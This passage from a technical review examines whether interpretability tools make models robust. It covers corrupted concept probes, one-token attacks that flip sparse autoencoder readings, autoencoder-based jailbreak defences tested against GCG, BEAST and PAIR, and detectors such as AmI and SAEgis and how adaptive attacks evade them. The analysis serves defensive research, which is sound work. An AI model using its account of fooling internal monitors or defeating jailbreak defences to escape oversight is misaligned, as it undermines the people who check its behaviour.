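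The abstract also combines figures from two different models. Accuracy was 72.2 per cent without the method, and the model with the distance of over 4,200 lost 10.6 percentage points. The small loss of accuracy comes from the other model, which had 70.2 per cent accuracy and a distance of 14.30. Even that distance is hard to believe, because it would require complete reversals of about 204 of the 312 concepts, and the species include several albatrosses, which surely share more concepts than that.

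Sridhar argues that a larger distance between concepts also protects against attacks that alter the picture. If the concept readings move by at most L for each unit of change in the picture, an attacker who needs a concept change of a given size must change the picture by at least that size divided by L. This is true, but the protection could be negligible. With an L of 1,000, a concept change of 14.3 might need a picture change of only 0.0143, far below the ℓ2 budgets normally used in attacks on photographs. Sridhar does not measure L, and the only evidence from altered pictures is two illustrated examples. Measuring robust accuracy under a strong pixel attack, at a stated budget, would show whether the method makes the model harder to fool.

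## The stability of concept readings from probes and sparse autoencoders

Most image classifiers and language models have no named concepts built in, so researchers get concept readings by attaching a tool to the finished model that reads its activations, usually a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. A tool that only reads activations can't make the model harder to fool. An attacker may also be able to fool the tool without changing the model's answers, much as attacks on bottleneck models can erase concepts without changing the label.

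### Corrupting a probe's examples

A linear concept probe learns "striped" from a few dozen example pictures. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) altered these examples by at most 8/255, without changing the network or the pictures it classified. They used Kim and colleagues' method to measure how much a move towards "striped" raises the "zebra" score in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. At four layers, the measure was 0.69, 0.90, 0.66 and 0.68 with clean examples, and 0.29, 0.39, 0.32 and 0.42 with altered ones. A user given the altered examples would conclude that stripes mattered about half as much to the network as the clean examples indicated.

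The same kind of change could also create a false connection. Altered pictures of corgis made "corgi" look important to the network's recognition of honeycombs, and the same worked for dumbbells. A corrupted set of examples would mislead everyone who used it. Striped examples altered for InceptionV1 also lowered the scores in two networks with different designs, at all but one of the layers tested. Inspecting the concept might not reveal the corruption. When Brown and Kvinge visualised the corrupted directions, the results still resembled the original concepts, apart from some odd colours.

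Random noise on the examples lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62 at one layer but by no more than 0.08 at the other three, so most of the damage came from how the attacker chose the changes. This attacker needs access to the stored examples, which is harder to get than control of a single input. The network is also partly responsible, because its activations shift for the altered examples, as they do for any adversarial example, and the probe then learns from the shifted activations. An adversarially trained network might give steadier concept directions, but Brown and Kvinge tested only ordinary networks.

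### Readings that change with one token

A sparse autoencoder needs no example pictures, so an attacker has to change the input. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) studied such attacks on three language models in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They let the attacker change one token (a word or part of a word) and compared the autoencoder's most active directions before and after.

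For harmful requests to the model Gemma2-9B, the changed text shared only about 20 to 30 per cent of its most active directions with the original. In attempts to imitate the readings of an unrelated harmless text, a one-token change nearly doubled the overlap with that text. The researchers could also switch more than 60 per cent of individually chosen directions on or off, and about 90 per cent when they tried only to switch them off. They consistently failed only with the directions that started with the lowest activations, many of which probably never activate on any input.

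Li and colleagues say that the changes did not notably affect the models' own activations. As evidence, they trained separate linear probes to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful or a film review positive. After the changes, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and at most 1.5 points more often in Gemma2-9B. The models' summaries of the texts also rarely mentioned the new token.

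This shows that the broad topic survived, but not that the activations barely moved. A probe for one yes-or-no question can stay correct while the activations move a long way in directions that don't affect its output. An autoencoder calculates its readings from the activations alone, so the readings can't change unless the activations do.

Some of the instability arises without an attacker. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap fell to between 66 and 73 per cent. But synonyms never switched any of the individually chosen directions on or off, so a direction could seem stable when tested with reworded sentences even if a chosen token could switch it off. Li and colleagues did this even to directions with clear, consistent descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of autoencoder directions. Those descriptions summarise the ordinary texts that activate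 a direction, so they are good evidence of how it responds to similar texts but provide little evidence of how it responds to text chosen to defeat it.

The instability may come partly from the cutoff that many autoencoders apply. Suppose an autoencoder keeps the three directions with the highest scores, and the top four scores are 0.90, 0.70, 0.42 and 0.41. A shift of 0.02 can swap the last two and so replace one of the three reported concepts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by paraphrasing texts for GPT-2, an older language model. Directions closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for those furthest from it.

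When the autoencoder kept 128 directions instead of 32, the chance that a rarely active direction survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the activations more accurately. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee stable readings. Huang and colleagues changed the training to protect directions near the cutoff, which raised survival by about 9 percentage points, but they did not test the modified autoencoder against an attacker.

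### Routing a language model through an autoencoder

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that language models became harder to attack with an autoencoder inside them, even though the findings above make autoencoders look like a poor basis for security. Without changing the model's weights, they replaced the activations at one middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the later layers did not receive what the autoencoder failed to capture.

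The attacks were jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Saiyed and colleagues tested six models on about 218 harmful requests each and counted the harmful answers. Median attack success fell from 55 to 19 per cent for the gradient-based attack GCG and from 19 to 10 per cent for the gradient-free attack BEAST. The results for individual models indicate that these medians come from attacks created separately for each version, with full access to the autoencoder.

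The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer, with and without GCG. A "transferred" attack is made on the ordinary model and then used on the modified one.

| Model | Ordinary model, no attack | Ordinary model, attacked | Modified model, no attack | Modified model, transferred attack | Modified model, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
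| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

The fall in BEAST's success rate means little, because the attack worked less well than sending the harmful requests unchanged. With no attack, the ordinary models answered a median of about 26 per cent of the requests, compared with 19 per cent under BEAST. The autoencoder roughly halved both figures.

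GCG is a more serious test. Averaged over the models, it raised the rate of harmful answers from 30.9 to 59.4 per cent in the ordinary versions, but only from 16.0 to 23.2 per cent in the modified ones. On the two Llama models, however, the direct attack did worse than both the plain request and the transferred attack, although an attacker with full access could have used either of those instead. Athalye and colleagues listed worse results from an attack with more access as a symptom of gradient masking.

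Saiyed and colleagues reject gradient masking as an explanation because gradients still pass through the autoencoder, but those gradients can be a poor guide for an attack. A direction that is switched off usually has a gradient of zero, which gives the attack no information about the effect of switching it on. The attacks were also still improving. When the researchers tripled the number of steps, the success rate of attacks made through Llama's autoencoder and then tried on the ordinary Llama model rose from 24 to 64 per cent.

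A fairer estimate uses each model's most successful option, including the plain request. The median success rate is then about 25 per cent for the modified models and 53 per cent for the ordinary ones. The protection is smaller than the headline figure, but still substantial.

How often attacks succeeded depended on the autoencoder's settings, which Saiyed and colleagues tested mainly with transferred attacks. In Gemma-2 9B, these attacks succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time when the autoencoder used about 11 directions per token, and 21.2 per cent of the time when it used about 310. The autoencoder's layer mattered even more, with success rates of 0.9 per cent at layer 5, 13.9 per cent at layer 20 and 51.4 per cent at layer 35. In Llama 8B, transferred attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time at every layer tested up to the 19th, and 6 to 7 per cent of the time at later layers.

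The effect on ordinary performance is largely unknown. Saiyed and colleagues checked for side effects using harmful requests with no attack added. For example, Llama 8B gave harmful answers to 23.9 per cent of these with the autoencoder at layer 27, compared with 18.8 per cent without it. They don't report a standard test of knowledge or of following instructions. This is a serious omission, because a low rate of harmful answers could also mean that the model is writing nonsense.

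Another of their results hints at this problem. On a set of ready-made jailbreak prompts, a harm classifier rated 16.0 per cent of the modified models' answers as harmful, compared with 23.2 per cent for the original models. But the modified models did not refuse more often, since a simple check found no refusal in about 96 per cent of answers from either version. Some answers may have become less harmful only because they became less useful. A second harm classifier found a smaller drop, from 44.8 to 41.4 per cent.

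### Interpretability or compression?

This defence doesn't depend on what the autoencoder's directions mean, since nobody interprets them or chooses which to keep. Saiyed and colleagues attribute the protection to a bottleneck, and the results for sparsity fit that explanation, since an autoencoder that uses fewer directions discards more information. Attack texts may also be especially hard to reconstruct. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that reconstruction error and the number of spurious concepts both rise as inputs become less like ordinary text. If the autoencoder reconstructs a strange string of tokens badly, it may lose whatever made the attack succeed.

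To test whether interpretability contributes to the protection, researchers would need to replace the autoencoder with a bottleneck that loses as much information but has no meaningful directions. They would check that both versions of the model do equally well on ordinary tasks, then attack each one directly. If the replacement protected the model equally well, compression would be enough to explain the result. If it protected the model less, the learned directions would matter, though not necessarily because people can name them.

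Saiyed and colleagues did not run this control, and apparently nobody else has. The closest study, *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), compares two ways of compressing a classifier's input, one with sparse weights and one without, and reports that sparsity improves robustness. But it doesn't separate the effect of sparsity from that of interpretability, since a feature that uses only a few inputs may also be easier to understand. Matched controls are feasible. For the different task of suppressing private information, *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) replaces each chosen direction with 20 random ones from the same dictionary, at the same strength.

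A supposedly meaningless bottleneck is harder to design than it sounds, because it can score almost as well as a real one on the usual test of interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at, or close to, random values. They then had a language model describe what activates each direction, and tested whether the description predicted when the direction would activate on other texts. Autoencoders whose directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

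A version that keeps the encoder fixed, the part that decides which directions activate, would make a better control, since only about 30 per cent of its directions scored above 0.7. But in one comparison it captured 60 per cent of the variation in the activations, against 85 per cent for a fully trained autoencoder, so researchers would first have to make the trained one lose as much. Korznikov and colleagues used their autoencoders to question how the field measures interpretability and did not test them under attack.

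### A defence without compression

Another defence removes compression from the question altogether. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, shift a few of the autoencoder's readings and convert the result back into activations. They then add back everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the model loses nothing. The whole procedure reduces to

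new activations = h + v

where h is the model's activations and v is a fixed vector that the researchers can calculate in advance. Any benefit has to come from the choice of v.

They compared this method with one that calculates its vector directly from the activations, without an autoencoder. They tested both against PAIR, a jailbreak attack that adapts to the model's replies, and allowed each method to lower the model's score on any of three ability measures by at most 25 points out of 100. The autoencoder method raised Llama's safety score from 17 to 67 out of 100, while the direct method raised it only to 18. The advantage was smaller on Gemma-2 9B, where the scores were 34 and 22. On the main set of jailbreaks, with a limit of 10 points, the two methods were almost level on Gemma, at 70.5 and 70.1.

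Assogba and colleagues also measured side effects. With the 10-point limit, Llama's safety score on the main set rose from 67.5 to 74.1, while its score for following instructions fell from 84.5 to 77.7. Its score on a test of knowledge hardly changed. With no limit, the safety score reached 99.3, but fluency fell from 99.8 to zero. Because it is easy to make a model almost perfectly safe by making it useless, the lack of ability tests is a serious gap in the evidence for Saiyed and colleagues' defence.

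Assogba and colleagues used an interpretability tool but selected directions statistically, by finding readings that changed consistently when a harmful request appeared inside a jailbreak. They did not select directions by description because they considered automatic descriptions too unreliable. Simpler ways of selecting directions did much more damage to the model's abilities.

Assogba and colleagues examined the selected directions afterwards and found many of them hard to understand. The top one for Llama responded to text about legal limits on speech, which seems relevant. The second had no discernible pattern, and the third responded to stories about musicians, many of which also mentioned danger or harm. An effective defence often needed tens or hundreds of directions, and the researchers say that interpreting single directions as explanations of behaviour "remains quite challenging".

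Their results suggest that an autoencoder can help researchers find a better vector because it separates the activations into parts that they can select individually. People don't have to understand the parts for this to work. Across 13 autoencoders for the Gemma models, neither sparsity nor reconstruction accuracy consistently predicted how well the defence worked. Saiyed and colleagues did find an effect of sparsity, but the two results are compatible because a sparser autoencoder discards more information in their method and none in this one.

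### Hard to attack through, easy to misread

Li and colleagues and Saiyed and colleagues tested autoencoders of different sizes at layer 30 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing one token was enough to replace most of the concepts read from the autoencoder at that layer. Yet when Saiyed and colleagues routed the model's activations through an autoencoder at the same layer, the success rate of transferred jailbreaks fell from 77.3 to 8.1 per cent.

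Both can be true because an attacker who wants a harmful answer has to move the reconstruction far enough, and in the right direction, to change what the later layers do, while an attacker who wants to change a reading only has to push one direction over a cutoff. Suppose a dictionary has separate directions for "apology" and "regret", each of length 1, with a dot product of 0.98. If a small change switches the first off and the second on at the same strength, the reported concept changes, but the reconstruction moves by only √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2 times that strength, which may not affect the later layers at all. In an image example from *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026), noise added to an autoencoder's readings raised the values for weak or absent concepts while the classifier's top label stayed the same.

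The readings can also stay nearly the same while the behaviour changes. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that behaviour researchers had suppressed through an autoencoder could often return while the suppressed readings stayed close to their set values. For refusals, the information responsible was mostly in the part of the activations that the autoencoder leaves unexplained. Saiyed and colleagues' defence discards that part, but a tool that only reads the layer leaves it for the model to use. An attacker may therefore be able to change the answer without disturbing the readings used to detect the attack.

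## Detecting attacks with concepts

Claim (d) is that concepts can expose an attack as it happens. Detectors built on this idea assume that when a network recognises a face correctly, its answer depends on features people can name, such as the eyes and nose. An attack leaves these features looking the same, so the wrong answer must depend on something else. A mismatch between the answer and the nameable features should therefore reveal the attack.

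This premise includes two assumptions. The first is that normal answers depend on features people can name. But ordinary networks also use fragile patterns on clean pictures, and the detector may raise false alarms when they do. The second is that an attack changes the answer without changing the concept readings to match, but attackers can alter the readings of both bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders.

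### Eyes, noses and mouths

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) built an attack detector called AmI for VGG-Face, a widely used face recognition network. They first found the units tied to each of four attributes: the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth.

To find the nose units, the researchers take a photograph of a face and replace its nose with other people's noses. Units whose activation changes by more than the median for their layer become candidates. The researchers then copy the original nose onto other faces and keep the candidates whose activation changes by no more than the median. A unit that passes both tests responds to changes in the nose but changes little when only the rest of the face is different. They repeat this for ten photographs and take a majority vote. No attribute ended up with more than 19 units in any layer, although the layers have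 between 64 and 4,096 units.

AmI then runs each new picture through the network twice. The first run is normal. In the second, AmI strengthens the attribute units at each layer and weakens any other units that are more active than the average attribute unit. If the two runs produce different identities, AmI flags the picture as an attack.

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack, with 100 attacked pictures for each. Some attacks made faint changes across the whole picture, while others added a visible patch or glasses. On average, AmI detected 94 per cent of the attacked pictures and raised false alarms on 9.91 per cent of normal ones. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the picture, detected 55 per cent and raised false alarms on 23.32 per cent.

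Testing units in both directions reduced false alarms. The false alarm rate rose to 20.41 per cent when the researchers only put other noses on the original face, and to 30.61 per cent when they only copied the original nose onto other faces.

It is less clear that AmI catches attacks because of the facial attributes. When Tao and colleagues left out the nose units, average detection fell by less than one percentage point, but false alarms rose to 27.41 per cent. When they weakened the other units without strengthening the attribute units, AmI still detected about 89 per cent of attacks. The attribute units may mainly keep the second run's answer stable on normal faces, while weakening the other units changes the answer on attacked ones. Strengthening the same number of randomly chosen units could test this, but Tao and colleagues don't report such a control.

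### Carlini's test and the retuned detector

None of the seven attacks was designed to evade AmI. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. Carlini tested untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong answer. AmI detected none of them, so it was more likely to flag an unmodified photograph than an attacked one.

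Carlini made the adversarial examples without using any knowledge of the detector, so this was not even an adaptive attack. The changes were also small. Tao and colleagues did not state a perturbation budget in their paper, but they told Carlini they had intended an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. That is about 2.6/255, roughly a third of the usual budget for small images.

Four years later, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, defended the method in part. They traced much of the disagreement to a setting called β, which controls how strongly AmI amplifies the attribute units. In the code, AmI multiplies each attribute unit's activation by

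2.15 − e^(−z/β)

where z is how far the activation lies above the minimum, in standard deviations. For a unit with a z of 3, the default β of 60 multiplies the activation by about 1.2, and a β of 5 multiplies it by about 1.6. A smaller β therefore makes the second run differ more from the first.

With the default setting, Ma and colleagues found that AmI detected 19 and 40 per cent of two kinds of patch attack, compared with the published 97 and 98 per cent. They matched the published figures exactly by choosing β separately for each attack, with values from 8 to 19. A defender can't do this without knowing which attack is coming. With β at 5, AmI also detected all four examples they show from Carlini's attack, which it had missed with β at 60.

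This result does not answer Carlini's criticism, because the defender has to choose β before the attacker chooses a picture. Ma and colleagues changed β after seeing which pictures AmI had missed, then tested the new value on those same pictures. An attacker who knew that β was now 5 would search for pictures that AmI misses at that value, and Ma and colleagues did not run that search.

Ma and colleagues also object that Carlini judged AmI only on examples it had missed. That would be an unfair way to estimate how many randomly chosen attacks AmI catches, but an attacker doesn't have to choose at random. If even one permitted alteration to a picture fools both the network and the detector, the system is not robust on that picture.

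In a later, fuller evaluation by two of the three researchers, the retuned detector caught every successful attack, but largely because it flagged almost every picture. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, used Carlini's code to produce 6,705 pictures and ran them all through AmI with β at 5. AmI flagged all 1,320 pictures that the original network got wrong, but it also flagged 4,948 (about 92 per cent) of the 5,385 that the network still got right.

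That 92 per cent comes from pictures that the attack code had processed without fooling the network, so it is not a false-alarm rate on normal photographs. The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile, because the original network got only 13 of 4,264 pictures wrong with β at 60, although β has no effect on that network. Still, a detection rate of 100 per cent means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

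Ma and Ye also found that AmI's results varied with the computer setup. It detected none of four attacked pictures on Linux with one software framework, and two of four on a Mac with another. Four pictures are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a detector whose results depend on the setup would be hard to rely on.

### Visual words and uncertain concepts

Another way to look for a mismatch is to compare the input with a picture of what the network has supposedly recognised. In *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) trained classifiers that store a set of "visual words". Each visual word is a list of feature values paired with a generated picture, such as one of a typical red lorry. The classifier measures how similar the parts of a new picture are to each visual word and uses those similarities to predict the label.

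If an attack makes this classifier label a frog as a lorry, the picture attached to the most active visual word should show a lorry. A second network compares that picture with the input and flags the input if the two appear to belong to different classes. A person could make the same comparison by eye.

The researchers scored the detector by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen attacked picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was at least 0.96 for all four standard attacks when the detector had trained on successful examples of the same attack.

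Unlike Tao and colleagues, Nakka and Salzmann also attacked the detector. An attacker with full access to the system fooled it 100 per cent of the time on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. A weaker adaptive attack, which took account of the detection strategy but did not use the second network, left the AUC between 0.96 and 0.97 on three datasets, so testing with that attack alone would have made the detector look robust. People can recognise the visual words, but the detector compares them with the input using an ordinary neural network, which an attacker can also fool.

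Adversarially training the second network reduced the success rate to 8 per cent on digits and 27.2 per cent on clothing. Nakka and Salzmann measured this on 1,000 pictures and do not report the same test on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was much easier to attack. As with concept bottleneck models, the protection came from robust training, and the visual words looked the same before and after it.

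Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, used named concepts without looking for a particular mismatch. They used labels from a vision-language model to train an autoencoder in which some outputs score concepts such as "beard" from 0 to 1. Their detector measures the uncertainty of these scores, which is lowest when every score is 0 or 1 and highest when every score is 0.5. The AUC was 0.94 and 0.97 for two networks on celebrity photographs, and 0.87 and 0.95 on ImageNet.

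All these results come from a single attack that takes one large step, one of the weakest in common use, and the experiments do not include an attack on the detector. Concepts can also be uncertain when the network makes an ordinary mistake. In the layer used for detection in the ImageNet ResNet-18, the average uncertainty was 0.185 for pictures the network classified correctly, 0.186 for attacked pictures and 0.191 for unaltered pictures it got wrong. A threshold on this measure could flag an ordinary mistake more readily than an attack, which might help someone decide when to distrust the network but would not identify attacks. The effect was also reversed in the first layer of the ImageNet vision transformer, where concepts were less uncertain for attacked pictures than for clean ones.

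### Why fixed attacks overstate detection

Detectors had failed in this way before AmI. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports tests of ten detectors and concludes that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic.

Adaptive testing then became common, but it was often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, several of them detectors. Nearly all the original papers had included some adaptive attack, yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every defence and substantially reduced its reported accuracy. Their attack reduced one detector's detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from the published 71.4 per cent to zero. They attribute that detector's design to the common misconception that oddities in the output of standard attacks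 will appear in all adversarial examples.

The same criticism applies to AmI's premise. Tao and colleagues showed that seven standard attacks made the two runs disagree, but they didn't show that every successful attack must do so.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that detection is an easy way around the problem. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier for attacks half as large. Suppose that a detector labels a clean picture correctly and, for every change up to a distance ε, either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. The classifier handles a picture that someone has altered by at most ε/2 as follows:

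1. It runs the detector. If there is no alarm, it returns the detector's label.
2. If there is an alarm, it searches all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that raises no alarm, and returns the label of that picture.

The search must succeed, because the clean picture lies within ε/2 of the input and raises no alarm. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one. Within that distance, the detector either labels a picture correctly or raises an alarm. The picture found raised no alarm, so its label is correct.

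The search would take far too long to run, but the proof gives a way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. For example, one published CIFAR-10 detector implied 75 per cent robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. If that were right, a slow classifier could reach 75 per cent at a budget of 1.45, where the best classifier known at the time reached 30 per cent. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. Tramèr thinks this is most likely because most of the detectors' designers had tested only fixed attacks.

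The proof applies whatever the detector measures, including named concepts. A concept-based detector that caught every attack within a normal budget would amount to a large advance in robust classification. Such a detector is possible, but a claim to have built one would need strong evidence. The proof does not cover visible patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not behave like a distance.

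### Sparse autoencoders in vision-language models

More recent detectors use sparse autoencoders and protect larger models. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take pictures as input and produce text. The researchers inserted autoencoders with 32,768 directions into Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, and trained them on ordinary pictures.

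To choose which directions to watch, they passed 800 clean and 100 attacked pictures through the model. The model divides each picture into many pieces, called image tokens, and each direction gets a score for the whole picture:

score = highest activation on any token × log(1 + number of tokens where the direction is active)

A direction that reaches an activation of 2 and is active on 200 tokens scores about 10.6, while one that reaches 6 but is active on only three tokens scores about 8.3. The formula therefore gives weight both to faint changes across the picture and to strong changes in one place. The researchers average each direction's score over the attacked pictures, subtract its average over the clean ones, and keep the 256 directions with the largest differences.

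For a new picture, SAEgis counts how many of these 256 directions are active on an average token. It sets the alarm threshold so that about 2 per cent of 100 other clean pictures would exceed it. This requires no attacked pictures, which is sensible because a defender rarely knows what future attacks will look like.

The best version averages the counts from three layers. When the training and test pictures came from the same dataset, it caught 97 per cent of attacks on average. A simpler detector that used the same layers without an autoencoder caught 98.6 per cent, so the autoencoder did not help in that case.

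The autoencoder helped considerably when the kind of picture changed, for example from photographs to medical images. SAEgis caught 96.2 per cent of attacks, and 93.1 per cent of its alarms were true. The simpler detector caught 99.9 per cent, but only 71.4 per cent of its alarms were true. Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked pictures, so false-alarm rates can be calculated from these figures. For SAEgis, the rate averaged nearly 8 per cent across the changes of dataset. The highest rate was 22 per cent, eleven times the target, when the threshold was chosen on medical images and the detector was tested on photographs.

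The researchers also chose directions using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them on two newer attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacked pictures detected for one of these, M-Attack.

| Detector | Photographs (NIPS17) | Photographs (LLaVA) | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, earliest vision layer | 91 | 98 | 83 |
| Autoencoder, layer leading into the language model | 35 | 58 | 30 |
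| Autoencoders, three layers | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| No autoencoder, three layers | 100 | 100 | 88 |

The results for the other new attack were similar, but the two tests were not very independent, because both attacks activated almost the same directions in the earliest layer.

### Are the useful directions concepts?

Among the single autoencoders, the one in the earliest vision layer, which the researchers describe as responding to textures and edges, did best on unseen attacks. The one in the later layer, where one would expect more meaningful features, missed most of the attacks on two of the three datasets. If the premise about nameable features explained the detector's success, the later layer should probably have outperformed the earliest one.

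The method does not use meaning to choose its 256 directions either. Nobody names them, and the method selects them only because they are more active on attacked pictures. It selects many of the same directions on photographs and on medical images, which have few objects in common, so the directions are more likely to respond to traces of the attack than to features such as a wheel or an ear.

SAEgis also never compares the directions with the model's answer, so it would give the same result whatever that answer was. AmI, by contrast, checks whether an answer disagrees with the features that should support it. The success of SAEgis is evidence that sparse autoencoders can separate traces of known attacks from ordinary content, and that this separation carries over to new kinds of picture, but it doesn't test whether attacked answers lack nameable reasons.

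All three attacks came from earlier work and were not designed to evade SAEgis, so the results do not show how it would perform against an adaptive attack that tries to avoid activating the chosen directions. In language models, changing one token was enough to switch off most chosen directions. This gives some reason to expect that such an attack could succeed, although nobody has shown the same for the directions SAEgis uses.

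### Patches against robots

Detecting an attack is only useful if the system can respond sensibly. A face recognition system can refuse a picture, but a robot mid-task still has to move. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, studied this problem in two models that turn camera pictures and written instructions into robot movements. The attacker places a printed-looking patch in the camera's view to disrupt the movements.

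Their defence uses a linear probe on one layer's activations to estimate whether a patch is present. When the probe flags a patch, the system reduces the contribution of a single sparse autoencoder direction, chosen because its activation rises and falls with the patch. In simulated tasks with the larger model, π0.5, the probe detected 82 to 85 per cent of the moments when a patch was visible, with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent.

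The robot benefited much less. With the patch appearing ten times during each task, π0.5 completed 26.0 per cent of tasks without the defence and 32.4 per cent with it. This was the largest of four improvements. The other three were between 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 500 attempts per condition. When the patch stayed in view throughout, the defence lowered the success rate from 12.4 to 9.0 per cent. A perfect detector would not have helped, since suppressing the direction whenever the patch was present lowered the success rate to 7.4 per cent.

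In further tests, the probe flagged every frame containing a patch of random noise, but only about 6 per cent of frames with a plain white patch and 2 per cent with a black one. It seems to have learned to detect noisy texture, whether or not anyone designed that texture to mislead the robot.

An ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot gripper did more damage than the optimised patch, reducing the success rate to 4.4 per cent with ten appearances. This challenges the premise behind concept-based detection. A model may go wrong because it responds to a recognisable object that an attacker has put in the scene, and a detector that looks for answers without recognisable reasons could miss the attack. A probe trained on the gripper picture let the defence raise the success rate to 33.6 per cent, but its false-alarm rate in a separate test was 9.45 per cent.

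Horiba and colleagues leave unseen attacks to future work, and they do not report a patch designed to avoid the probe.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector that worked as well in use as in these tests could produce mostly false alarms. Half the inputs in the SAEgis test sets were attacks, but attacks are probably a tiny share of the inputs to most real systems. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack and AmI's published figures hold. Among 100,000 inputs, AmI would detect 94 of the 100 attacks. It would also raise false alarms on 9.91 per cent of the 99,900 normal inputs, or about 9,900. Only about one alarm in 106 would be for a real attack.

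The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The second row uses SAEgis's 2 per cent false-alarm target and a round 90 per cent detection rate, and the third uses its worst result after a change of dataset.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmI, as published | 94% | 9.91% | 1 in 106 |
| 2 per cent target | 90% | 2% | 1 in 23 |
| SAEgis, medical images to photographs | 100% | 22% | 1 in 221 |
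| Robot probe, ten appearances of the patch | 84.9% | 0.71% | 1 in 9 |

The detector in the second row would look excellent on a test set that is half attacks, because 90 of every 92 alarms would be true. When only one input in 1,000 is an attack, the false-alarm rate matters much more than a few more points of detection. Raising AmI's detection from 94 to 100 per cent would increase the share of its alarms that are true only from one in 106 to one in 100. For half of its alarms to be true, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent, less than a hundredth of the published figure.

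How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the phone just asks for a passcode, its owner might tolerate a false alarm on one attempt in ten. If a person has to examine each flagged picture, AmI's published rates would mean checking about 105 normal pictures for every attack found. The calculation also assumes that attackers do not respond to the detector. Against the attacks in Carlini's test, AmI would detect nothing and still raise the same number of false alarms.

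## Predicting which inputs will fool a model from its concepts

To test claim (c), that the concepts found in a model predict which inputs will fool it, a researcher has to study the model, name an input that should fool it, and only then try that input. This also tests the interpretability tool. Many plausible descriptions of units are wrong, but a description that helps someone build an input that fools the network is probably at least partly right. Räuker and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability tools by practical tasks like this, including debugging and building attacks.

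### Copying and pasting objects

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues mapped what one layer of InceptionV1 responds to. They recorded the activations at one random position in each of a million ImageNet photographs, placed similar activations close together, and generated a picture for each small region of the map. They also estimated which classes each region supports.

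"Activation Atlas" compares the regions for "grey whale" and "great white shark" and finds a feature on the shark side that seems to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. If the network uses one feature for both, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball".

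Carter and colleagues then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The network assigned about two in five photographs to the predicted class, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the objects weren't changing the classification just by covering the whale. Photographs of unrelated objects would have been a stricter control, because whales and sharks look fairly similar and many kinds of distraction might make the network switch from one to the other.

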